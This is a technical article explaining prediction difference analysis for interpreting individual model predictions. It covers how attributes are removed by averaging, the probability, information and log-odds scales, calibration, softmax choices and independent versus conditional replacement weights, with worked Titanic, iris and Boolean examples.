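# Prediction difference analysis: scoring input attributes by averaging them out, and the problem of joint effects

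## What prediction difference analysis asks of a model

Prediction difference analysis explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. It scores each attribute of the input, such as a passenger's age or the brightness of a pixel, by how much the prediction changes when that attribute's value is unknown. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published the method in 2008, in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, for models that sort cases into classes. Later researchers extended it to images, to deep (many-layered) neural networks and to models that predict a quantity. Anyone who can run a model on inputs they choose can apply the method without looking inside the model.

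*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic. A simple model gives her a 67% chance of survival, while the figure for passengers in general is 32%. How much of her 67% depends on her sex, how much on her class and how much on her age?

The answer is easy for that model because it is a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the attributes are unrelated within each class and so multiplies together one factor per attribute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each term in the sum is one attribute's contribution. Being a woman raises her chance, travelling in third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. Most models can't be split into separate contributions this way. In a neural network, the effect of one attribute usually depends on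 the values of the others, and no term in the formula belongs to sex alone. Specialists have built explanation methods for many individual types of model, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that a user who swaps one model for a better one of a different type must then also learn a new kind of explanation, which a general method makes unnecessary.

### The definition

Write the model as a function f. It takes an input x made up of attributes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ (much of the literature calls them features) and returns a number, such as a price, or a list of probabilities, one for each class. With a list, the user picks the class of interest, usually the one the model favours, and f(x) then stands for the probability of that class. The prediction difference for attribute i is

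score of attribute i = f(x) − f(x without i)

A positive score means that knowing the value raised the prediction, and a negative score means that it lowered the prediction. A score of zero means that knowing the value made no difference while all the other values were known, which is a weaker claim than saying the attribute doesn't matter. Some versions compare the two predictions on another scale, such as log odds. The scores don't depend on the true outcome, so the woman in the example, who survived, would have the same scores if she had drowned.

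The first term takes one run of the model. The second is harder to compute because f requires a value for each of its n attributes. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sets out two conditions for a proper stand-in for f. It must agree with f when no attribute is missing, and it must not vary with the value of a missing attribute. Some popular techniques fail the second condition. Blurring part of a photograph, for example, leaves a large object such as a mountain visible, so the output still depends on what the blur was meant to remove.

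### Three ways to remove an attribute

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) lists three strategies from the 2008 paper. The most direct is to label the attribute's value as unknown. Naive Bayes handles this well because it can leave out the factor for that attribute. Few other classifiers accept a missing value, and an ordinary neural network has no input value that means "unknown" unless its developers trained it on data with missing values.

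Another strategy is to retrain the model without the attribute and use the new model's prediction. This requires one extra round of training per attribute, and even a 224 by 224 image has more than fifty thousand pixels. Both Zintgraf and colleagues and *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) rule it out for images for this reason.

Besides requiring more computation, retraining has another, perhaps more serious, problem: it produces a different model, which can learn to rely on the remaining attributes. Ferrettini, Aligon and Soulé-Dupuy (2020) found this in *Explaining single predictions* using Fisher's Iris data, a standard collection of measurements of three species of iris. They trained a decision tree, a model that classifies a flower through a series of threshold questions, and scored each attribute by retraining without it.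 The original tree identifies the species *setosa* by petal width alone, yet all four attributes, even petal width, scored exactly zero for these flowers. Without petal width, the retrained tree separated *setosa* by petal length and was just as confident.

Ferrettini and colleagues blame the definition, which in their view fails whenever two attributes carry the same information. In this example, though, much of the problem comes from retraining. Suppose the original tree is kept and given petal widths drawn at random from the whole collection, which holds fifty flowers of each species. About a third of those widths belong to *setosa*, so the average probability of *setosa* falls from 1 to roughly 1/3, and petal width scores about 2/3. This score reflects the tree's actual use of petal width. But replacement widths chosen to match the flower's short petals would bring the score back towards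 zero even with the original tree, so avoiding retraining does not fully solve the problem.

The calculation with random widths uses the remaining strategy, which became the standard one. This strategy leaves the model unchanged, fills the slot with values the attribute could have taken, and averages the outputs. In the Titanic case, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 17% for a man whose record otherwise matches the woman's, and that one person in five aboard was a woman. With sex unknown, the prediction is one fifth of 67% plus four fifths of 17%, or 27%. Her sex therefore scores 67 − 27 = 40 percentage points.

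Averaging works with any model that gives predictions, needs no further training, and examines the same model that produced the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 method retrained the classifier on subsets of the attributes. In 2010 they replaced this with averaging the predictions of a fixed model, partly because retraining caused problems of its own.

### The probability this requires

The weights in such an average are probabilities. A *distribution* assigns a probability to each value an attribute can take, and the probabilities add up to one. For sex in the invented example, they are 1/5 and 4/5. For a continuous quantity such as age, the distribution is a curve rather than a list of probabilities. Analysts seldom know the distribution, so they use the *empirical distribution* instead, which counts each value as often as it occurs in their data. The *expectation* of a model's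 output is its average, weighted by the probabilities of the inputs.

A *conditional probability*, written p(a | b), is the probability of a among the cases where b holds. Hardly any of the Titanic's crew were women, so p(woman | crew) was far lower than p(woman), the probability for everyone aboard. Two attributes are *independent* when knowing one doesn't change the distribution of the other, that is, when p(a | b) = p(a) for all their values, which was not true of sex and crew membership.

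Anyone who averages over replacement values must choose the *replacement distribution*, the probabilities with which those values are drawn. These probabilities either depend on the attributes that stay in place (conditional averaging) or do not (independent averaging). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two methods agree only when the attributes are mutually independent, which real attributes rarely are.

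### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A prediction difference is a *model-level* explanation, which describes what a model does with its input. A *domain-level* explanation describes the world the data came from, such as why women survived the Titanic more often or what distinguishes one iris from another. The two are easy to confuse, especially when the model is accurate. For example, the iris tree is about as accurate on *setosa* as a classifier can be, but it completely ignores petal length, which separates the species equally well. A botanist who took the tree's scores for facts about flowers would wrongly conclude that petal length is useless for recognising *setosa*.

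Prediction difference analysis is even further from answering causal questions. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs, from causal analysis, which concerns the effect of intervening on something, and they consider confusion between the two a major source of misreading where the stakes are high. The terminology adds to the confusion, because many authors call independent averaging "interventional". The intervention changes an entry in the model's input and does not show what would have happened to a passenger in different circumstances. The choice of replacement values also affects how closely the scores track the data rather than the model, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) follows earlier work in holding that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

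The scores are also *local*, meaning that each applies to a single input. A *global* explanation summarises a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and adding up prediction differences is a poor way to get one because positive and negative scores can cancel. In the invented Titanic numbers, the woman's sex scores +40 points. A man with the same record has a prediction of 17% against the same average of 27%, so his sex scores −10. Among one woman and four such men, the scores sum to zero, although sex shifts the prediction for all five. Global methods usually measure something else, such as how much the model's errors grow when one attribute's values are shuffled among all the cases, which is called the permutation test.

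### Gradients and occlusion

Two other families of methods explain single predictions by disturbing the input, and both are easy to confuse with this one.

Gradient methods measure the effect of an infinitely small change in an input. Zintgraf and colleagues compare their work with the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues (2013), which take the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. The derivative takes little computation in a neural network, but unlike the prediction difference, it measures how fast the output would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. In the iris tree, a tiny change to petal width does nothing unless the flower is right at the threshold, so the derivative is zero, whereas the prediction difference under independent averaging was about 2/3. The derivative can also be large while the prediction difference is small, if the output changes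 sharply near one value but is much the same over most of the attribute's range. For an attribute such as sex, a tiny change has no meaning.

Occlusion makes one large change to the input, so its result depends on the filler chosen to replace the hidden part. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a grey patch across an image and watched the probability of the correct class, and other versions set the hidden inputs to zero. Zero may be an acceptable filler for a pixel, but in a column of ages it describes a newborn baby, and a model may well have learned something about babies. Similarly, a grey patch is a poor way to hide part of a grey object, such as an elephant. Averaging over many plausible fillers reduces the influence of any one of them. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, treat occlusion as prediction difference analysis with a single replacement. They place inpainting,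 in which a generative model fills the hole with one invented patch, in the same group, and they warn that such single-shot scores may be unreliable.

### How the method developed, and its relatives

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published the idea in 2008, as did Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*. Two years later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of no other general methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. They judged that the two methods, despite several differences, shared one basic approach. Both take the model's prediction and subtract its average prediction as the attribute varies.

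Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko already counted neural networks among the models their method could explain. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) and its fuller successor by Zintgraf and colleagues a year later extended the method to deep networks that classify images. The 2008 method had treated the removed attribute as independent of the rest, which is a crude assumption for a pixel surrounded by similar pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues instead drew replacements that fit the surrounding patch of the image. They removed whole patches at a time because they expected the loss of one pixel to have little effect on a network's output. They also applied the method within the network, averaging over the possible values of one unit to see how a unit in a later layer responds.

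Blücher and colleagues revised the method in 2021 under the short name PredDiff. They defined the missing-value prediction as a conditional expectation, treated regression (predicting a quantity) and classification separately, and added a measure of how sets of attributes act jointly. They complained that researchers in the intervening years had applied the method to many images without testing its limits in a controlled setting.

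By then there were many related methods. Covert and colleagues counted 26 that explain a model by removing parts of its input, and found that each can be specified by three choices: how to remove attributes, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the results, either as a score for each attribute or as a selection of attributes. The table compares some of these methods.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
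| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PredDiff | average over values that fit the rest | one prediction | remove one attribute |
| Occlusion | set to zero | one prediction | remove one attribute |
| Permutation test | average over values drawn independently | error over a dataset | remove one attribute |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | retrain | error over a dataset | remove one attribute |
| SHAP | average, conditional or independent | one prediction | Shapley value |

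The Shapley value in the last row averages an attribute's contribution over all the orders in which the attributes could become known, so it also covers cases where other attributes are missing.

Covert and colleagues' entry for PredDiff describes the 2017 version. The original 2008 version, which uses independent averaging, would be classified slightly differently. It removes attributes in the same way as the permutation test, but measures the effect on a single prediction rather than on the error over a dataset. Two people who both report "prediction differences" may therefore have computed different things.

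A newer framework by Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), which *GRANITE* (2026) adopts, keeps the removal step and the distinction between local and global, and classifies scores by how much of the attributes' joint effects they include. The prediction difference is a "full" effect, meaning an attribute's influence when all the others are present. According to Blücher and colleagues, removing one attribute while the others keep their values captures its own effect together with every joint effect it has with them, and the single score does not separate its own effect from the joint ones.

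## Computing the scores for one prediction

The 2008 procedure needs a trained model, one input x, a class c to explain, and a count of how often each value of each attribute occurs in the training data. It runs as follows:

1. Run the model on x and note the probability it gives to c.
2. Pick an attribute. Put each of its possible values into x in turn, leave the rest of x alone, and run the model each time.
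3. Average the resulting probabilities of c, weighting each value by its *prior probability*, which is its share of the training data.
4. Compare this average with the probability from step 1, in the simplest version by subtracting it.
5. Put the original value back and go on to the next attribute.

Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, writes the third step as

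p(c | x without i) ≈ Σₐ p(xᵢ = a) · p(c | x with xᵢ set to a)

where the sum runs over every value a of attribute i. The sign is ≈ rather than = because this is independent averaging, a simplification that the next section examines.

If attribute i has mᵢ values, the procedure takes 1 + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ runs of the model. One of the values tried for each attribute is the original, whose output is already known from step 1, so a program can skip one run per attribute. A Titanic record with four values for class (first, second, third or crew), two for age and two for sex takes nine runs, or six with the repeats skipped. The number of runs stays manageable because it is a sum over attributes rather than a product. Most classifiers return the probabilities of all classes at once, so explaining every class takes no more runs than explaining one.

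When an attribute has too many values to try, the analyst can draw a sample of S replacement values and take the plain average, which takes 1 + nS runs. How large S must be depends on the problem. Zintgraf and colleagues used ten draws per image patch and noticed no significant difference with more. Blücher and colleagues used 600 for small pictures of handwritten digits. They also resample their existing draws (bootstrapping) to put error bars on each score, which requires no further runs.

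### Numerical attributes

For numeric attributes such as age, Robnik-Šikonja cuts the range into intervals (*discretisation*). The midpoint of each interval serves as a replacement value, weighted by the share of training cases in that interval. His R package, ExplainPrediction, chooses the cut points using ReliefF, an algorithm that rates attributes by how well their values distinguish similar cases of different classes.

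The number of intervals can change the score, and using more does not always make it more accurate. Suppose a model takes two numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predicts class 1 with certainty when both lie on the same side of 0.5. For the input (0.9, 0.8), half of all replacements for the first number would flip the prediction, so the correct score is 0.5. Two intervals have their midpoints at 0.25 and 0.75 and give the correct score. With three intervals, one midpoint falls on the boundary, and the score is 1/3 or 2/3 depending on which side the model assigns it to. With fifteen intervals, one midpoint also falls on the boundary, but it carries only a fifteenth of the weight, so the score is 0.47 or 0.53. If a smoother model gave a probability of 0.5 at the boundary, the score would be 0.5 in all three cases.

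Midpoints can also represent their intervals poorly. If most fares in an interval from 100 to 500 are near 100, few passengers paid close to the midpoint of 300. Drawing actual values from the training data avoids both problems, but it requires more runs or adds some sampling noise.

### A worked example

Take an invented case with four attributes, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are. The class is

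C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃)

so C is 1 when A₁ is 1 and the next two attributes agree, while A₄ plays no part. Assume a model that has learned this rule perfectly and give it the input (1, 0, 0, 1). A₁ is 1 and A₂ equals A₃, so the model gives class 1 a probability of 1.

| Attribute removed | Output with 0 | Output with 1 | Average | Probability difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
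| A₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These scores are sensible for this input, because changing any of the first three attributes would change the prediction. (They are less satisfactory when all the attributes are 0, which a later section covers.) However, the scores do not reveal the rule. Robnik-Šikonja's 2018 paper uses a different rule, in which the class is 1 when an odd number of the first three attributes are 1. A perfect model of that rule also gives each of the three a score of 0.5 and A₄ a score of 0.

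### Three scales for the difference

Write p for the model's probability with the attribute known and p′ for the average with it unknown. The 2008 method offers three ways to compare them:

- *Probability difference*: p − p′.
- *Information difference*: log₂ p − log₂ p′. One bit means that knowing the attribute doubled the probability.
- *Weight of evidence*: log₂ [p / (1 − p)] − log₂ [p′ / (1 − p′)]. The quantity in each bracket is the *odds*, the probability of the class divided by the probability of everything else, and one bit means that knowing the attribute doubled the odds.

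The last of these goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, and credit analysts have long used a version of it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a typical case. The estimated chance that an applicant will default is 10% without their record of revolving credit and 20% with it. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence is 0.81 in the natural logarithms the paper uses, or 1.17 bits. For the same change, the information difference is exactly 1 bit and the probability difference is 10 percentage points.

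Increases from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are both 10 points, but the first is only 0.58 bits of weight of evidence and the second is about 3.6 bits. This is because log odds magnify changes near both 0% and 100%, whereas the information difference magnifies only changes near 0%.

Logarithms raise a difficulty for the Boolean model, because a probability of 1 has infinite odds and the logarithm of 0 does not exist. The usual remedy is the *Laplace correction*, which replaces every probability p with

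(pN + 1) / (N + K)

where N is the number of training cases and K the number of classes. The correction treats p as a share of N cases and adds one imaginary case to every class. Suppose the training data held each of the 16 possible inputs once. Then N is 16 and K is 2, so 1 becomes 17/18, 0 becomes 1/18, and 0.5 stays as it is. It makes no difference whether the correction comes before or after the averaging.

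For A₁, the three scales then give:

| Scale | For class 1 | For class 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability difference (uncorrected) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Information difference | 0.92 bits | −3.17 bits |
| Weight of evidence | 4.09 bits | −4.09 bits |

The corrected odds of class 1 are 17 to 1 with A₁ known and 1 to 1 with A₁ unknown, so A₁ scores log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits. A₂ and A₃ also score 4.09 bits, and A₄ scores 0.

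The information difference gives the two classes scores of different sizes. Learning A₁ raises the probability of class 1 from 1/2 to 17/18, a score of 0.92 bits, and lowers the probability of class 0 from 1/2 to 1/18, a score of −3.17 bits. A user who asks why the model chose class 1 and a user who asks why it rejected class 0 get very different numbers, although with two classes they are asking the same question. On the other two scales, switching classes changes only the sign of the score. With two classes, the weight of evidence for class 1 is the information difference for class 1 minus that for class 0, or 0.92 + 3.17 = 4.09.

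All three versions average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm. Sudjianto and Burakov show that averaging a model's log odds directly, as someone with access to them might prefer, gives a different answer. If the log odds (in natural units) are 0 for one replacement value and 4 for another, and the two values are equally likely, the average log odds are 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, and the log odds of their average are 1.05. If the input itself has log odds of 4, the attribute scores 2 when the log odds are averaged and 2.95 when the probabilities are averaged.

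For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a price, Robnik-Šikonja's package offers only the plain difference, since there are no odds to compute. Blücher and colleagues show that in a linear model, this difference for an attribute with coefficient β is β times the gap between the attribute's value and its average replacement value.

### What the Laplace correction does to a certain prediction

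The score of 4.09 bits depends heavily on the correction, because when a prediction falls from 1 to 0.5, the score depends only on N. With N = 1,000, the same model, input and rule would give A₁ a score of log₂ 1,001, or about 9.97 bits. Each doubling of N adds nearly one bit.

The choice of N matters much less when the model is not certain. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a score of 3.17 bits without any correction, 3.16 with N = 1,000 and 2.57 with N = 16. The problem mainly affects models that often return exactly 0 or 1, as decision trees do. ExplainPrediction sets N to the number of training rows by default, so two analysts who train equally certain models on tables of different lengths will report different amounts of evidence.

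Tying N to the data makes sense if a model estimates a probability by counting cases, because a thousand cases without an exception are stronger grounds for near-certainty than sixteen. But a neural network does not count cases, and even in a decision tree the relevant number would be the cases in one leaf, not in the whole table. For such models, the correction is just a way to keep the logarithm finite. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, does this more explicitly by clipping every probability to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. With two classes, this caps the log odds at about the same value as a Laplace correction with N of about 10,000.

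### Why averaging can stand in for dropping an attribute

Naive Bayes can simply leave an attribute out, so it provides a check on whether averaging is a fair substitute. In one common form, the classifier starts from the prior probability of the class and multiplies it by one ratio per attribute:

p(c | x) = p(c) · [p(c | x₁) / p(c)] · [p(c | x₂) / p(c)] · …

Each ratio expresses how much that value alone raises or lowers the probability of the class. When we average over the values of x₁, weighted by their prior probabilities, only the first ratio varies. Its numerator, p(c | x₁), averages to p(c), because the overall probability of a class is the weighted average of its probability for each value of x₁. The ratio therefore averages to 1, so averaging over x₁ gives exactly the same prediction as leaving x₁ out.

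This proof treats the product as a probability, which is valid only if the attributes are independent of each other across the whole population as well as within each class. Suppose two classes of patient are equally common, and each of two symptoms occurs in 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0. For a patient with both symptoms, the product for class 1 is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 1.62, which is too large to be a probability. Practical versions of naive Bayes rescale the products so that they sum to one across the classes, which gives this patient a 98.8% chance of belonging to class 1.

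After rescaling, leaving an attribute out and averaging over its values can give different results. With the first symptom left out, the classifier gives 90%. Averaging over that symptom with prior weights gives 74.4%, the midpoint between 98.8% (symptom present) and 50% (symptom absent). The prior weights count the absent case too heavily, since 82% of patients with the second symptom also have the first. With weights of 82% and 18%, the average is exactly 90%. So the two operations are equivalent for independent attributes, or for weights that take the kept attributes into account.

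The example also shows why the weight of evidence is appealing. Dropping either symptom lowers the odds from 81 to 9, so each symptom scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The two scores add up to 6.34 bits, exactly the log odds of the full prediction. The scores on the other two scales don't add up to the full prediction.

### Which scale to use

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko recommend the weight of evidence, and Zintgraf and colleagues kept it when they applied the method to images. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey by Covert and colleagues, treats log odds only as a substitute for the class probability. That is right for many purposes, because all three scores fall as p′ rises with p fixed. For one prediction and one class, they therefore always give each attribute the same sign, for or against the class, and rank the attributes in the same order.

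The scale matters once someone adds scores, averages them or compares them between inputs. Shapley values average many differences, so even their sign can depend on the scale. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) gives an example from a language model that simulated people's choices between options. Words describing the options' attributes received a median of 19.1% of the total Shapley credit with log odds, 16.4% with probabilities and 24.2% with log probabilities. Of 784 scores, 100 did not have the same sign with log odds as with log probabilities.

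The practical argument for log odds is that probabilities close to 0 or 1 change little even when the evidence changes a lot. Delaunay studied language models that answer a fixed question with probabilities instead of text, and these often give their top answer a probability above 95%. He describes a case where two cues support the same answer and removing one lowers the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8, in natural units. That is a loss of 2.5 bits of evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943, and the information difference is only 0.07 bits. In his experiments, though, computing Shapley values on log odds brought no consistent benefit on natural text. With rules he had planted, it made joint effects of the OR type easier to recover and those of the AND type harder.

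Blücher and colleagues use the information difference and reject both probability differences and log odds. They call a classifier non-interacting for a pair of attributes if the two are independent within every class when the remaining attributes are fixed. For such a pair, they hold that the score for removing both should equal the sum of the separate scores. They argue that only differences of log probabilities meet this requirement, provided that the analyst draws the two replacements independently of each other (a *factorising* replacement distribution).

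Suppose the class probability is a product of one factor per attribute. For example, a model gives a class a probability of 0.8 when two conditions both hold, the failure of either one halves this, and each holds half the time. Averaging out one condition gives 0.6, and averaging out both gives 0.45. The information differences add up, at 0.415 bits for each condition and 0.830 for the pair. The probability differences do not (0.2 and 0.2 against 0.35), and neither do the weights of evidence (1.42 and 1.42 against 2.29).

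But the other class in this model has probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which are not a product of two factors, and its information differences don't add up, since they are −1 bit for each condition and −1.46 bits for both together. The two-symptom classifier is a stricter test because it meets the definition of non-interacting for both classes. Independent draws give information differences of 0.41 bits for each symptom and 0.98 bits for the pair, which is 0.16 bits more than the sum of the two. Plain probability differences happen to add up there, at 24.4 points each and 48.8 together. If the analyst drops the symptoms rather than averaging them out with prior weights, the weight of evidence adds up instead, as it does for any non-interacting classifier with two classes.

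Blücher and colleagues' result therefore requires both a replacement distribution that factorises and attributes that are independent in the population the classifier describes. They note that the simplest way to secure that independence makes one of the two attributes useless for the prediction. Their preference is reasonable for classifiers that come close to the product form, but it doesn't overturn the 2008 recommendation in general. The best scale depends on how the analyst removes attributes. For ranking the attributes in one prediction, any of the three scales will do, and the probability difference is the easiest to explain.

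### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability of a class belong to that class. Blücher and colleagues point out that averaging a model's outputs gives the probability of the class with an attribute unknown only if the model is calibrated. Many neural networks are overconfident, so the researchers correct them with *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw class scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities.

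This can change the scores a good deal. In the earlier example, the input had log odds of 4, the replacements had 0 and 4, and the attribute scored 2.95. With T = 2, the input's log odds become 2, the replacements' become 0 and 2, and the score falls to 1.20. Which score is right matters to anyone who reads the scores as amounts of evidence.

Good calibration on ordinary inputs may not be enough, because most of the runs use altered ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured calibration after replacing attributes with their mean, or parts of images with zeros or a blur. Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest calibration error in seven of eight combinations of network type and tabular dataset. On images with parts replaced by zeros, it reduced the largest error for three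 networks but raised it from 0.262 to 0.306 for the fourth, a vision transformer. Their alternative, ReCalX, learns a separate temperature for each level of alteration, defined by the fraction of the input replaced. It reduced the largest error in every case, to 0.008 for the vision transformer.

The repair also seems to improve the explanations. On a dataset about electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three attributes that each explanation ranked highest and retrained the model. The loss, a measure of the model's error, rose by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Both rankings used Shapley values, which require removing many attributes at once. The problem is probably milder for prediction difference analysis, which replaces one attribute at a time, because calibration error on tabular data tended to grow with the share of attributes replaced. This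 is less certain for images, since one network, a ResNet50, was worst calibrated when little of the image was missing.

Plain probability differences from the original model correctly describe its outputs, whether or not it is calibrated. A bank that acts on an overconfident model's outputs is acting on the uncorrected probabilities. Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first for a given input, but it does change the numbers that go into the average. Calibration becomes necessary when the user wants to treat the average as a real probability, or the bits as real evidence.

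### Before and after the softmax

The last step in most neural classifiers is the *softmax*. It takes the exponential of each class's raw score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one. An analyst can use the scores from before or after this step to measure the effect of removing an attribute. Raw scores are not probabilities, so Zintgraf and colleagues average them and subtract the average from the original score. They call the result the *activation difference*.

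A raw score reflects the evidence for one class without regard to the others. After the softmax, a class can lose probability because the evidence for it has weakened or because the evidence for another class has strengthened. Zintgraf and colleagues compare maps computed before and after the softmax for a picture of an elephant, where the network's three leading classes are all kinds of elephant. The three maps from before the softmax look much alike, since similar features identify every kind. The maps from after it differ, and they highlight the ears as the feature that distinguishes the kinds.

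Suppose that hiding the trunk lowers the raw scores of all three elephant classes by 2. Each class then has an activation difference of 2 for the trunk. If the three classes together have almost all the probability both before and after the trunk is hidden, their probabilities hardly change, and the trunk's score is close to zero on every scale that uses probabilities. That would mislead someone who wants to know why the network predicted an elephant at all, but not someone who wants to know why it predicted the African elephant in particular.

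Researchers who study gradient-based heat maps disagree about the same choice. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) says the choice is still debated, although most of these methods use raw scores. It proves that for Grad-CAM, a popular method of this kind, the map after the softmax is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's raw-score map and those of the other classes, with more probable classes getting more weight. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using the scores after the softmax because developers train networks to get the probabilities right. Training procedures that take raw scores as input still apply a softmax internally.

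Raw scores also call for caution because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two networks could give identical probabilities for every input but have different raw scores, and hence different activation differences. The weight of evidence avoids this problem. With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two raw scores, so the same amount added to both cancels out.

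### From single predictions to a summary of the model

Scores for many inputs can be combined to describe the whole model. Robnik-Šikonja demonstrates this with two bar charts for a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) trained on the Titanic data. The scores are weights of evidence for survival.

The first chart explains the prediction for a man travelling first class, for whom the forest predicted a 32% chance of survival, and who did survive. The thick bars, one for each attribute, show that his sex counted against survival, his class counted in favour, and being an adult made little difference. The thinner bars above them show the average score of the same value over all the cases, with positive and negative scores averaged separately. Travelling first class helped this man less than it helped first-class passengers on average.

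The thin bars for "male" point in both directions. Since the data has only two sexes, a man's score can be positive only if the forest would have given a woman with an otherwise identical record a lower chance. So the forest must reverse the usual pattern for some combinations of class and age, perhaps those with few passengers to learn from. The explanation of a single passenger would not have shown this.

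The second chart covers the whole model, with a pair of bars for each value and each attribute. Sex has the strongest effect. Being in first or second class, being female and being a child mostly raise the chance of survival, while being in third class lowers it.

Positive and negative differences must be averaged separately because, if attributes are independent, the probability differences for any one attribute average to zero over the population, whatever the model does. For example, the invented scores for sex in the previous section give an average positive effect of 8 points and an average negative effect of 8 points across the five passengers.

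The problems of the scale also affect the lengths of the bars. One passenger with a score of 9.97 bits adds about as much to an average as a hundred passengers with a tenth of a bit each, and that 9.97 may come more from the Laplace correction than from the forest. A summary in probability differences is less affected, since no single score can exceed 1.

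## Choosing the values that replace a removed attribute

The 2008 procedure weights each replacement value by its share of the whole training set, whatever the rest of the input looks like. Exact averaging requires different weights. To predict survival for a passenger whose sex is unknown, take everyone who matches the passenger's known attributes, split them into men and women, and average the two survival rates in proportion to the sizes of the groups. In general,

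p(c | x without i) = Σₐ p(xᵢ = a | the other attributes) · p(c | x with xᵢ set to a)

The 2008 method uses overall frequencies in place of conditional ones, which are usually harder to count. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, the nineteen remaining after one is removed can combine in 524,288 ways, and a dataset of ordinary size has no cases for most of these combinations.

This substitution began as a shortcut, but some researchers now hold that overall frequencies are the right weights even when the conditional probabilities are known. Others hold that these weights make explanations misleading. Sarpong and Commey think the corresponding choice is often the one that matters most in calculating Shapley values.

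### Three sets of weights

Besides independent averaging (overall frequencies) and conditional averaging (frequencies among matching cases), there is *uniform averaging*, which gives every possible value the same weight. Take the invented Titanic numbers again, with 67% for the woman, 17% for an otherwise identical man and one woman in every five people aboard. Suppose also that women made up one in four of the adults in third class. The woman's sex then scores:

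| Averaging | Weight on "female" | Prediction with sex unknown | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1/2 | 42% | 25 points |
| Independent | 1/5 | 27% | 40 points |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 29.5% | 37.5 points |

For an attribute with two values, the probability difference is the gap between the two predictions (here 50 points) times the weight of the value that the input does not have. Changing the weights can make the score larger or smaller but can't change its sign.

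When an attribute has more than two possible values, the choice between independent and conditional averaging can also change the sign of its score. Suppose a linear model adds one point to a credit score for every $10,000 of income, and an applicant earns $80,000. If applicants earn $50,000 on average, independent averaging gives her income a score of +3. If applicants who match her in occupation, age and address earn $100,000 on average, conditional averaging gives it −2. Both scores are correct, but the first compares her income with the average for all applicants, and the second with the average for applicants like her.

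Uniform averaging needs no data, but its scores depend on how the values are listed. The Titanic records have four values for class, one of which is "crew". If the records had split the crew into deck, engine room and restaurant staff, the crew's total weight would have risen from a quarter to a half, even though the people aboard were the same. For a numerical attribute, the analyst must also choose where the range begins and ends. Drawing ages evenly from 0 to 100, for example, would greatly overrepresent the elderly. For these reasons, the serious choice is usually between independent and conditional averaging.

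### Two attributes that nearly always agree

Suppose a model takes two yes-or-no attributes, A and B. Each equals 1 in half of all cases, and they agree in 95% of cases. The model outputs the value of A and ignores B, so it predicts 1 when both equal 1.

Independent averaging sets A to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half, so the average output is 0.5 and A scores 0.5. Conditional averaging takes B into account. A is 1 in 95% of the cases where B is 1, so the average output is 0.95 and A scores only 0.05. B scores 0 under both methods because changing it never changes the output.

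The model relies on A alone, yet A's score falls by a factor of ten under conditional averaging because B carries nearly the same information. But when A is 1 and B is 0, the weight on A = 1 is only 5%, so A scores 0.95. Under conditional averaging, an attribute scores highly when the model uses it and its value differs from what would be expected given the other attributes.

### Why an ignored attribute scores zero

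B's score of zero does not depend on the numbers in the example. If a model ignores attribute i, then f(x with xᵢ set to a) = f(x) for every value a. For any weights w(a) that add up to 1,

Σₐ w(a) · f(x with xᵢ set to a) = f(x) · Σₐ w(a) = f(x)

so the prediction difference is f(x) − f(x) = 0. The proof makes no use of where the weights come from. It covers all three kinds of averaging, and it would hold even if the analyst had estimated the conditional probabilities very badly. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, make the same point about methods that measure importance over a whole dataset by altering one attribute at a time.

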